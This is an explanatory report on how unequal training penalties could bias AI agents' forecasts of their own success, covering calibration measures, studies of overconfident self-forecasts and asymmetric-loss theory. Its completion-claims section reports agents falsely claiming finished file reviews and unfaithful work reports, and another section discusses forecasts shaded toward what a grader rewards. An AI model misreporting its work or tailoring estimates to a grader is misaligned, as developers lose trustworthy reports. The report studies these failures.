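# How unequal training penalties bias AI systems' predictions of their own success

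## What does it mean for a model to predict its own success without bias?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code, sometimes for hours. Before giving it a task, a developer can ask how likely it is to finish. The answer is a self-forecast, a prediction that a system makes about its own success before or during the work. It helps the developer decide whether to delegate the task and how closely to check the result. Training shapes these forecasts, and a training penalty can be asymmetric, meaning that it is larger for errors in one direction than in the other. If training penalizes forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low, the system may earn the most reward by giving a lower forecast than its own information supports. The opposite penalty may lead it to give a higher one.

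Suppose a coding agent fixes 60% of the bugs of a certain kind, and a developer asks how likely it is to fix a new one. If the agent knows nothing else about this bug, the unbiased answer is 60%. Answering 75% would be overclaiming, and 50% would be underclaiming. The agent will still fail on 40% of these bugs, so a single failure doesn't make the 60% wrong.

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's success rate on a question as its chance of a correct answer over such random attempts, and estimates it by running the model up to 50 times. A 60% success rate over a class of bugs can mean that the agent has a 60% chance of fixing each bug, or that it always fixes 60 bugs in 100 and never fixes the other 40. Predicting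 60% each time is right on average in both cases, but in the second the agent could still find out which bugs it can fix.

### Forecasts, completion claims and refusals

Researchers collect self-forecasts in several ways. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on terminal tasks, the model sees only the task instruction and gives five estimates, which the researchers average. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) let the forecasting agent read the code first, without running or changing anything, and also ask for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the work. They describe the target as the "probability that I succeed", given the information available at that moment. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the same target at every step, the chance that the whole task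 succeeds given the history so far. It rejects using the chance that the current step is correct, because many routes can lead to a solution and a single step often has no clear right answer. An unbiased forecast can therefore change as the agent works. If an agent starts at 60% and then finds that the relevant module is missing, its forecast should drop, perhaps by a lot.

A completion claim states, after the work, that the task is done, so an observer can check it against the record. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, count a final response as an overclaim when evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, whether or not the task succeeded. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and used the transcripts to count the files each agent had read from. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs,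 and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a complete review. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports, and they point out that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and a successful one inaccurately. These findings tell us little about forecasts, since the agent in the example may reasonably forecast a 60% chance of success, fail, and then falsely claim to have succeeded.

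The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query; for an agent, it also covers declining to attempt a task. The decision to abstain depends on the stakes as well as the odds of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The agent with a 60% chance of fixing the bug expects to gain 20 cents (0.6 − 0.4) and should accept. If failure costs $2 instead, the agent expects to lose 20 cents and should decline, though its chance of success hasn't changed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept far fewer contracts, while its stated probabilities fell comparatively little, so a drop in attempts is weak evidence of a drop in forecasts.

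The question "will you finish?" can also confuse whether a task is feasible with whether a given agent will succeed at it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Agentic Self-Awareness*. No agent can recover eleven records if only five ever existed. The bugs in the running example are all fixable, so the 60% describes the agent rather than the feasibility of the task.

### A yes, a share or a probability

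The developer's question admits three forms of answer, and the same agent can look biased in one and unbiased in another.

A yes or no is the coarsest form of prediction. If an agent has a 60% chance of fixing each bug of a certain kind and always gives the likelier answer, it will say yes every time and be right six times in ten. No other fixed answer would be right more often, though the agent will look wildly optimistic to anyone who reads each yes as certainty.

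The second form is a quantity, such as the share of subtasks the agent will finish. Suppose each job has ten subtasks, and the agent completes five on average when it fails. Its average share is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. So "I expect to finish 80% of it" and "I have a 60% chance of finishing it" describe the same agent, and neither overstates its success. A question about a share should also specify the average or the median, because here the average is 80% and the median is 100%.

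The third form, a probability, can express the 60% directly. It is also the form for which statisticians have the best-developed tools.

### Scoring a batch of forecasts

A single outcome can't show that a 60% prediction was too high, so measuring bias requires a batch of predictions. Suppose the agent takes on 100 bugs, 50 easier and 50 harder, and fixes 60 of them, 40 easier and 20 harder. It can tell easier bugs from harder ones but has no other information about its chances. That information supports a prediction of 80% for each easier bug and 40% for each harder one, but the agent states 90% and 50%.

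A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, stress that calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so assessing it requires outcomes as well as forecasts. Here the agent fixed 80% of the bugs to which it gave 90%, and 40% of those to which it gave 50%. Both success rates are ten points below the predictions. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average size of these gaps weighted by group size, which here is 0.10.

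Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate. The average of 90% and 50% is 70%, the success rate is 60%, and the difference is +10 points. A negative difference means underconfidence.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Averaged over all 100 bugs, the inflated forecasts score 0.21, while forecasts of 80% and 40% would have scored 0.20.

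Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Its standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Sixty successes and 40 failures make 2,400 pairs. In 1,200 of them, the success was an easier bug and had the higher forecast. In 200, the success was a harder bug and had the lower forecast, and the other 1,000 pairs are ties. The AUROC is therefore (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

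Other ways of answering on the same 100 bugs compare as follows.

| Stated for easier / harder bugs | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 90% / 50% | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 70% / 30% | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 100% / 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

An agent that fixes 60% of bugs and always predicts a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are useless for choosing between bugs. If it instead predicts 100% on the easier half and 20% on the harder half, its average overconfidence is still zero, but only because it overestimates its chances on the easier half and underestimates them by the same amount on the harder half.

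The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true probability earns the best expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, every other answer does worse. If an agent has a true chance of 0.6 of fixing a bug and states *q*, its expected penalty is 0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*² = 0.24 + (*q* − 0.6)². This penalty is lowest at 0.6 and rises equally on both sides, so stating either 50% or 70% adds 0.01.

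### Why a good ranking can hide a uniform bias

The first four rows of the table have the same AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Changing the forecasts without changing their order does not affect it, a limitation that *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable language models' scores are, also notes. Suppose training doubled the odds behind every forecast. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure; doubling them adds a constant to their logarithm, the log-odds.) Then 40% becomes 57%, 60% becomes 75% and 80% becomes 89%. The agent would overstate every probability but still put every task in the right order.

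Even a perfect AUROC doesn't rule out bias. Suppose the agent gives a 95% chance of success to each of the 60 bugs it goes on to fix and 90% to each of the 40 it does not. It ranks every success above every failure, so its AUROC is 1, but its average forecast is 93% and its success rate is only 60%. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example of the opposite error, a model with perfect AUROC whose highest stated confidence is one in a thousand.

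Kaddour and colleagues saw this distinction when they asked reviewing agents to look for bugs in a finished patch before estimating its chance of success. Overconfidence fell. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts dropped by 0.11 for patches that worked and 0.12 for patches that did not, a nearly uniform shift that added no information about which patches worked. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts dropped by 0.05 and 0.18, which looks more like real detection, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. A uniform shift would show in the level of the forecasts, so researchers need to examine that level to find the effect of an asymmetric penalty.

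### How a reward becomes a habit of reporting

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making behaviour that earned higher reward more likely. For example, the agent might attempt one bug eight times, opening each attempt with a forecast. By chance, some attempts state 50%, some 60% and some 70%. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt's score from a grader with the group's average, then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely. If attempts that open with 50% score slightly higher on average over thousands of bugs, the agent drifts towards saying 50% about bugs like these. This can happen without the agent working out what the penalty is or wanting reward at all. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues more generally that reward strengthens certain actions in certain situations, and that a system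 can act on the resulting habits without aiming at reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes the same process as selection among patterns inside the model, which gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward.

Habit may not fully explain underclaiming, since that second essay also counts deliberate reward-seeking among the patterns that training can select. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests how far a model's behaviour shifts with its beliefs about what a grader prefers, and finds that the shift tends to grow from early to late reinforcement learning. A habitual underclaimer would presumably give everyone the same estimate of 50%, whereas a model that tracks what it thinks the grader prefers might give 50% to one questioner and 70% to another.

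### Information, report and behaviour

A penalty on forecasts can change what the model knows about its chances, for instance by training it to notice what makes a bug hard. It can also change the number the model reports given the same information, or how the model works on the task. Only a change in what it reports given the same information is a bias in the sense used here, and a shift in forecasts alone does not show which of the three changed.

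There is decent evidence that a model can have internal information about its chances of success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict success before the model wrote anything. On mathematics problems, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 for one small model, but only 0.64 for a larger one at its highest reasoning setting. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the internal direction that tracks accuracy is nearly at right angles to the one that tracks stated confidence. They moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99% by pushing activations along the confidence direction while the model rated its confidence without solving the problems.

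Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model that forecasts world events and found the same split, in the terms of the table above. A probe and the model's stated confidence discriminated about equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's calibration error was 0.044 and the stated confidence's was 0.093. The researchers fitted the probe to known outcomes, which would tend to calibrate it. The result therefore shows that the activations contain enough information for a good forecast, but not that the model holds a correct probability and then misstates it.

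A model can also fail to act on information it has. Chen and colleagues tested an agent on 64 impossible tasks. It identified the obstacle in 84.4% of cases, but stopped and gave the right reason in 40.6%. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) likewise warns that successfully reading a model's internal state does not mean one can predict what the model will do.

A training penalty can change the coding agent's success rate by changing how much effort it makes. Suppose a new penalty leads the agent to run its tests twice, and its success rate rises from 60% to 70%. If it still predicts 60%, its prediction is now ten points too low. A prediction of 70% would be accurate, but would look inflated if compared only with the agent's forecast from before the training. A fair test therefore has to measure the success rate again after the new training.

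Suppose the agent still fixes 60% of these bugs, with the same information and effort. A developer tired of agents that promise too much might penalize overclaiming more than underclaiming. The agent might then still answer 60%, or it might answer something lower. Another developer's grader might give credit for confident language, which in effect penalizes underclaiming more, and the agent's answer might or might not rise above 60%. The form of the question may matter as much as the penalty. An agent that can only answer yes or no may keep saying yes until the penalty for a false yes is large enough, and then switch to no on every bug at once, while a stated probability can change by a few points or not at all.

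## How accurately do current models predict their own success?

When researchers ask models to estimate their chance of success before starting a task, the average estimate is almost always higher than the actual success rate. The same models can usually tell easier tasks from harder ones, though often only slightly better than chance. Models are also sometimes too pessimistic, mostly when they make forecasts late in a task or estimate how long the work will take.

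### Forecasts with money at stake

Barkan and colleagues published the broadest set of experiments in December 2025. They began with 1,140 short Python problems from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read each problem and estimated their percentage chance of solving it, without solving it. They attempted it in a separate session. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a "very costly mistake", so any bias in the wording was against optimism. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing problems they would solve from ones they would fail. The researchers had switched off the models' private reasoning, because a model that can think first may solve the problem and then present the result as a prediction. These results therefore don't measure how well the same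 models would predict if they had time to think.

Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each increase in general capability. Discrimination also tended to improve, but it started low, and most Claude models discriminated worse than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either measure, so more capable models are not reliably better at predicting their own success.

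The second experiment used the coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences of nine contracts, and each model could see its earlier decisions and the results of the contracts it had accepted. Half the problems came from a set of 271 that all the original models had solved, and half from a set of 193 that all of them had failed. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. The prompt's only information about difficulty was that some contracts were very hard, so a high forecast on the first contract is partly excusable. But every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth contract, when it had up to eight earlier results to learn from.

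GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth one, and it made money. Its discrimination had not improved. It had always been able to rank the contracts to some extent, but this didn't help while it was accepting nearly all of them.

The poor decisions came mainly from the inflated forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for a forecast cut-off above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Nearly all decisions fitted such a cut-off, and the cut-offs implied that every model was risk-averse. Because of the cut-offs, a small drop in forecasts can cause a large drop in acceptances. With a cut-off of 70%, for example, a model would accept every contract it forecast at 75% and decline every contract it forecast at 65%.

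The response format slightly weakens the evidence for rational decisions, because the models had to write the forecast and then the decision on one line. Their decisions may have followed the forecasts partly because the forecasts were already written. Still, if decisions do follow stated forecasts, a training penalty that shifts the forecasts could also change which tasks an agent takes on.

### Forecasts during the work

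Barkan and colleagues expected an agent to predict its own success better as it got to know a task. They tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which the agent must fix real reported bugs by editing a software repository. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it estimated its chance of succeeding. The researchers told it that accurate estimates mattered more than fixing the bug.

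All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their discrimination between the two rose early and later fell below its starting level. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and it was the weakest model in the experiment. Models with private reasoning switched on did no better than models without it.

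Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts drifted in the opposite direction. In February 2026 they published results for three newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. A separate copy of the same model, rather than the agent doing the work, made the forecasts after reading the repository, the record of the work so far, or the finished patch.

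| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Reviewing the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Reviewing it after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

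The abstract describes agents that succeed 22% of the time but predict 77%. These figures are for Gemini 3 Pro and come from reviews of finished patches, so the 77% isn't strictly a forecast. The model's forecasts before starting work were worse, averaging 99%, which leaves almost no room to rate one task above another.

Using each model's overall success rate as the forecast for every task would have been more accurate than using the forecasts the models made before the work. The constant forecast would have had Brier scores (lower is better) of about 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34 for the models' own forecasts. The AUROCs of the models' forecasts were 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, and with only 100 tasks it is hard to be sure that any of the three is better than chance.

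Claude Opus 4.5's 17% at the three-quarter mark is a rare case of underconfidence, ten points below its success rate. The falling confidence in the middle rows carried little information, because the average estimates for attempts that would succeed and those that would fail stayed within five points of each other throughout. A model reading a half-finished attempt sees missing pieces whether or not the attempt is going well, and the prompt also told it to look for signs of confusion. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the working agent judged its own progress. The tasks and models also differed, so it is unclear which difference made confidence move in the opposite direction.

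### What a search for bugs changes

The last estimates in the table come from a reworded prompt. It told the model to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving a probability, whereas the ordinary review asked whether the patch was correct. One patch that failed had added a single line to make a book catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, after tracing the output code and finding that it would still drop the identifier.

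Across the 100 tasks, the new wording lowered average estimates by 12 to 15 points. The share of failed patches given an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The cost of a review more than doubled, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates dropped by nearly the same amount on failed and working patches. For Claude Opus 4.5, they dropped by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on working ones, which suggests that the search found some real faults, though chance could also explain the difference.

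All three models remained overconfident by 20 points or more, but rewording the question had moved the average forecast by 12 to 15 points without any training. If forecasts shift by that much after a developer changes the training penalties, the shift is weak evidence that the penalties caused it unless the question stayed exactly the same.

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models are overconfident because they favour their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini 3 Pro's, and Gemini 3 Pro also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher, by 19 points. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main cause.

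### Results from the second half of 2026

*Blind Spots* (October 2026) compared three models on terminal tasks, jobs an agent does by typing commands, such as configuring a server or repairing a repository. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model (its trained parameters can be downloaded by anyone), and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small ones. The researchers ran each model 32 times on every task to measure its success rate much more reliably than a single attempt would. On the easier of two benchmarks, forecasts exceeded success rates by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, but by slightly less than their success rates fell.

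Tmax-9B is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, so comparing them shows what the extra training changed. On the easier benchmark, the success rate rose from 42% to 55%, while the average forecast fell from about 80% to about 77%. Calibration improved mostly because the model got better at the tasks, with little of the improvement coming from lower forecasts.

A model's forecast may have little to do with its own ability. On one task in the study, which involved authentication over a websocket (a type of network connection), GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it. The two models seem to have judged the task in much the same way, and the resulting forecast happened to be roughly right for GLM-5.2.

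A much larger gap comes from research mathematics. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, choosing only ones it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its probability for each (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model then worked on them until September 1, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers removed conjectures that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The average forecast was 61.7%, but the model settled nine, or 10.3%.

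Its forecasts still ranked the conjectures usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it gave itself at least a 75% chance of settling, compared with five of the other 70. But there were only nine successes, and they were not independent, because one line of argument settled three linked problems and another settled two. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

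The way the model chose the conjectures exaggerates the gap. Even if a forecaster's random errors average out over all open conjectures, it will look overconfident on a list of only those it rates above 50%, because it will mostly pick ones it happened to overrate. A calibrated forecaster would still succeed on 60% of the listed conjectures it rates at 60%. The study therefore shows that this model's high forecasts were far too high, but not whether it would also be too optimistic about conjectures it expects to fail on.

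*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but asked them to forecast time rather than success. Each model estimated how many minutes it would need for each of 222 tasks, and the researchers compared the estimates with separate runs that had no time limit. The estimates were too long in 63% of cases for Claude Fable 5.1, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which typically predicted about three times the time it needed. A general habit of optimism would not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol underestimates its speed while the related model Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances with the conjectures.

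Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran preliminary experiments in which agents rebuilt a program from its compiled version and its documentation, then rated their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s when it scored below 50 on hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than ten points.

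Claude Opus 5's ratings may be low mainly because they vary little, rather than because the model has the opposite bias. It scored 96.8 on these tasks, so it could overrate itself by only about three points but underrate itself by far more. An agent that always answered 86 would underrate itself if it had Claude Opus 5's results and slightly overrate itself if it had GPT-5.6 Sol's, which averaged 82. On one program where both models did badly, each guessed about 70, and the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

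### Completion claims

An agent that has finished a task can check the record of what it did, so its completion claims might be expected to be more accurate than its forecasts. Smyth and colleagues tested this with OverclaimBench, published in September 2026, a set of five review jobs such as auditing a billing service for security problems or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within what each model could read at once. The scoring was lenient, since a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count the model as having read from it.

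Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed to have completed the task, and in another 27.5% its final report did not disclose the gap. The researchers call both kinds of report misleading. Together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs and about 55% of all runs. Agents admitted the gap in the remaining fifth of the incomplete runs.

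| Model | Incomplete runs | Of these, false claim of completeness | Of these, gap not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but often kept quiet, so it looks either very honest or fairly typical, depending on whether silence counts against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures come from 40 runs because it refused the three jobs that involved code. More capable models within a family were no more honest about incomplete reviews. The false claims also hid real failures. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that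 had read from every file missed 32.4%.

Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to elicit this behaviour, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce it, so the rates don't apply to agent work in general. More importantly for bias, the scoring detects only overclaiming. An agent that read every file but reported skipping some would count as complete. OverclaimBench therefore can't show whether overclaiming, though common, is more common than underclaiming.

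Two other studies suggest that it is. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared final reports with the record of what each agent had run and the feedback it had received. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for a final program file that differed from every version it had run. Another 21 reports admitted partial work or failure, and the record contradicted none of them.

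Yang and colleagues studied claims that coding agents retracted after users challenged them. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated success. But users have little reason to challenge an agent that understates its success, so this sample would contain few understatements even if they were common.

An agent can make a wrong forecast because it had no way of knowing better. A false claim to have read a file is much harder to excuse, since the agent's own transcript shows whether it did. The agent may have lost track of what it read, but it could have checked or said that it wasn't sure. None of these studies collected forecasts and completion claims from the same agents on the same tasks, so it remains unclear whether the models that overclaim most after the work also predict too much success before it.

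### Why the direction of error doesn't identify a cause

Training may have punished these models more for underclaiming than for overclaiming, but these results don't show that it did. Smyth and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that training may reward the appearance of completion, which they did not test. The researchers received most of these models already trained and had not set the rewards. Showing that a penalty caused the bias would require training two copies of a model that differ only in the penalty, then measuring each copy's forecasts and success rate.

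Without that comparison, researchers can't be sure even whether the penalties raised or lowered a model's forecasts. Suppose the coding agent that fixes 60% of its bugs would have forecast 90% before any penalty, and its developer then penalizes overclaiming heavily, which lowers the forecast to 75%. An outside researcher would measure 15 points of overconfidence and might well guess that training had rewarded optimism rather than penalized it.

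Several other explanations could account for the same results. The best supported is that models lack information about their own abilities and guess from how a task looks. The websocket task fits this explanation well. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also supports it, finding that models can accurately report performance figures they have been given but struggle to form a trustworthy view of their abilities from experience. The contract experiment fits too, since models kept expecting success after repeated failures.

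Ignorance alone would explain why models' predictions are far off, but not why they are too high. The models might be giving roughly the same estimate for every task. A model that always predicts about an 80% chance of success will look overconfident on hard benchmarks and underconfident on easy ones, and most of the benchmarks here were hard for the models tested. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 mostly older models on problems that combined two subjects, and every model had an average confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%. But a fixed guess doesn't explain why the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, even though they were learning more about the task at each step.

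Wang tested whether showing a model its own scores would reduce how often it went ahead on a task in one of its weak subjects and got it wrong. It made no significant difference, which suggests that missing information isn't the whole problem. An outside system that used the same scores to decide which tasks the model could handle alone cut such failures from 60% to 14%. The experiment tracked only what the models did, though, so their forecasts might have improved even if their behaviour stayed the same.

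A model's information about itself may also be out of date. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that training a model to judge its abilities can change those abilities. Training usually makes models more capable, so a model with an outdated view of itself should tend to underestimate its success. Outdated self-knowledge therefore explains overconfidence poorly, though it might help explain why agents expect tasks to take them longer than they do.

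Unclear grading may also explain part of the gap between forecasts and results. An agent may forecast that it will produce a sensible fix, while the grader runs hidden tests that require something more specific. In the conjecture study, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave two answers that were correct for the question as written but exploited a missing condition, and the researchers did not count them as solutions. Accepting both would raise its successes from nine to 11 of the 92 conjectures that were still open when it made its forecasts, which would narrow the gap of about 50 percentage points by about two. Hidden tests could matter more for large software repairs, and a researcher could check this by showing the agent the tests before asking for a forecast.

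Training can reduce some of the error. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarding an agent for forecasts that matched its results cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 in a simulated household. The agent therefore probably had access to the information it needed for better forecasts, but the result doesn't establish whether the original error came from a penalty, a fixed guess or something else.

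## Which forecast pays best when one kind of error costs more?

A grader only finds out whether a coding agent fixed a bug, so it has to compare the agent's forecast with the outcome. If it knew that the agent had a 60% chance of success, it could penalize overclaiming four times as heavily as underclaiming without causing bias, because an answer of 60% would contain no error to penalize. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, distinguish error measured against the true probability from error measured against the outcome. An uncertain agent can't avoid the second kind. It can only choose which direction of error to risk, so if one direction carries a heavier penalty, it does better by leaning the other way.

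How far a model must lean toward the less penalized error to maximize its expected reward depends on the form of the answer. The calculations below set the penalty for overclaiming at four times the penalty for underclaiming (4:1), and then the reverse (1:4). They show which answer has the highest expected reward, but a trained model may not learn to give it.

### Yes or no

Suppose a false yes costs c_over, a false no costs c_under, and correct answers cost nothing. If the agent's chance of success is *p*, saying yes costs (1 − *p*) × c_over on average and saying no costs *p* × c_under. Yes is therefore cheaper whenever

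*p* > c_over / (c_over + c_under).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold for any decision between two options. If a wrong yes is penalized four times as much as a wrong no, the threshold is 0.8. An agent with a 60% chance of success should then say no, because its average penalty would be 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for saying yes and 0.6 for saying no. If the penalties are reversed, the threshold is 0.2, and the same agent should say yes.

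At 4:1, then, an agent that fixes most bugs of this kind scores best by answering that it will fix none of them. Elkan describes a similar case, in which a bank refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more. The refusal is sensible, but it doesn't mean the bank believes the payment is fraudulent.

Rewards for correct answers also move the threshold, because it depends on the difference in score between a right and a wrong answer for each outcome. Suppose the grader still subtracts 4 points for a false yes and 1 for a false no, but also adds 2 for a correct yes. The difference is now 4 points when the agent fails and 3 when it succeeds, so the threshold for saying yes falls from 80% to 4/7, or about 57%. An agent whose chance of success is between those two values should now say yes, but a developer who looked only at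 the penalties would expect it to say no.

### An amount

The developer might instead ask what share of a large job the agent will finish. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about the share follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 points. (Shares can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%, but only about 2% of this distribution lies outside those limits.)

The simplest unequal penalty is 4 for each point of overclaiming and 1 for each point of underclaiming. Raising the forecast by one point then adds 4 to the penalty if the result is lower than the forecast and subtracts 1 if it is higher. The two effects balance when the result has a 20% chance of being lower, so the best forecast is the 20th percentile of the distribution, which is 43%. If the penalties are reversed to 1:4, the best forecast is the 80th percentile, 77%. With equal penalties, it is the median.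 Statisticians call all such points quantiles.

Economists worked out this theory for business forecasts. Granger's *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, published in 1969 and reprinted in 2001, argued that the costs of errors in economics and management are often lopsided, and proposed adding a constant bias to the forecast to allow for this. In the mid-1970s Varian introduced a smoother penalty, now called linex, in a study of real estate assessment. It rises roughly exponentially on one side of zero and roughly linearly on the other. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, writes it as

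*b*(e^(*a*Δ) − *a*Δ − 1),

where Δ is the forecast minus the outcome, *b* sets the overall scale, and a positive *a* makes overclaiming the expensive side. For a normal distribution, the best forecast is the mean minus *a* times half the variance.

To compare this with the 4:1 penalty, we can choose *a* so that the penalty for overclaiming by 20 points is four times the penalty for underclaiming by 20 points. With shares written as decimals, *a* is about 10.25. The variance is 0.2² = 0.04, so the best forecast is 10.25 × 0.04 / 2, or about 20 points, below the mean. That puts it just under 40%. If underclaiming carries the larger penalty instead, the best forecast is just over 80%.

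Granger's constant bias is right only if the uncertainty is constant. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) showed that the best bias changes with the forecaster's uncertainty at the time. The table gives the best forecast for jobs with the same 60% mean when overclaiming is penalized more heavily than underclaiming.

| Standard deviation | Linear penalty, 4:1 | Linex penalty, *a* = 10.25 |
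|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 43% | 40% |
| 10 points | 52% | 55% |
| 5 points | 56% | 59% |
| 0 | 60% | 60% |

Halving the standard deviation halves the bias under the linear penalty and quarters it under linex. Christoffersen and Diebold also found that a constant bias suited to average conditions can be worse than no bias when uncertainty is low. Suppose an agent has learned to subtract 20 points from every forecast because its jobs usually have a standard deviation of 20 points. On a routine job with a standard deviation of 5, its expected linex penalty would be almost nine times that of an agent that answered 60% without adjustment.

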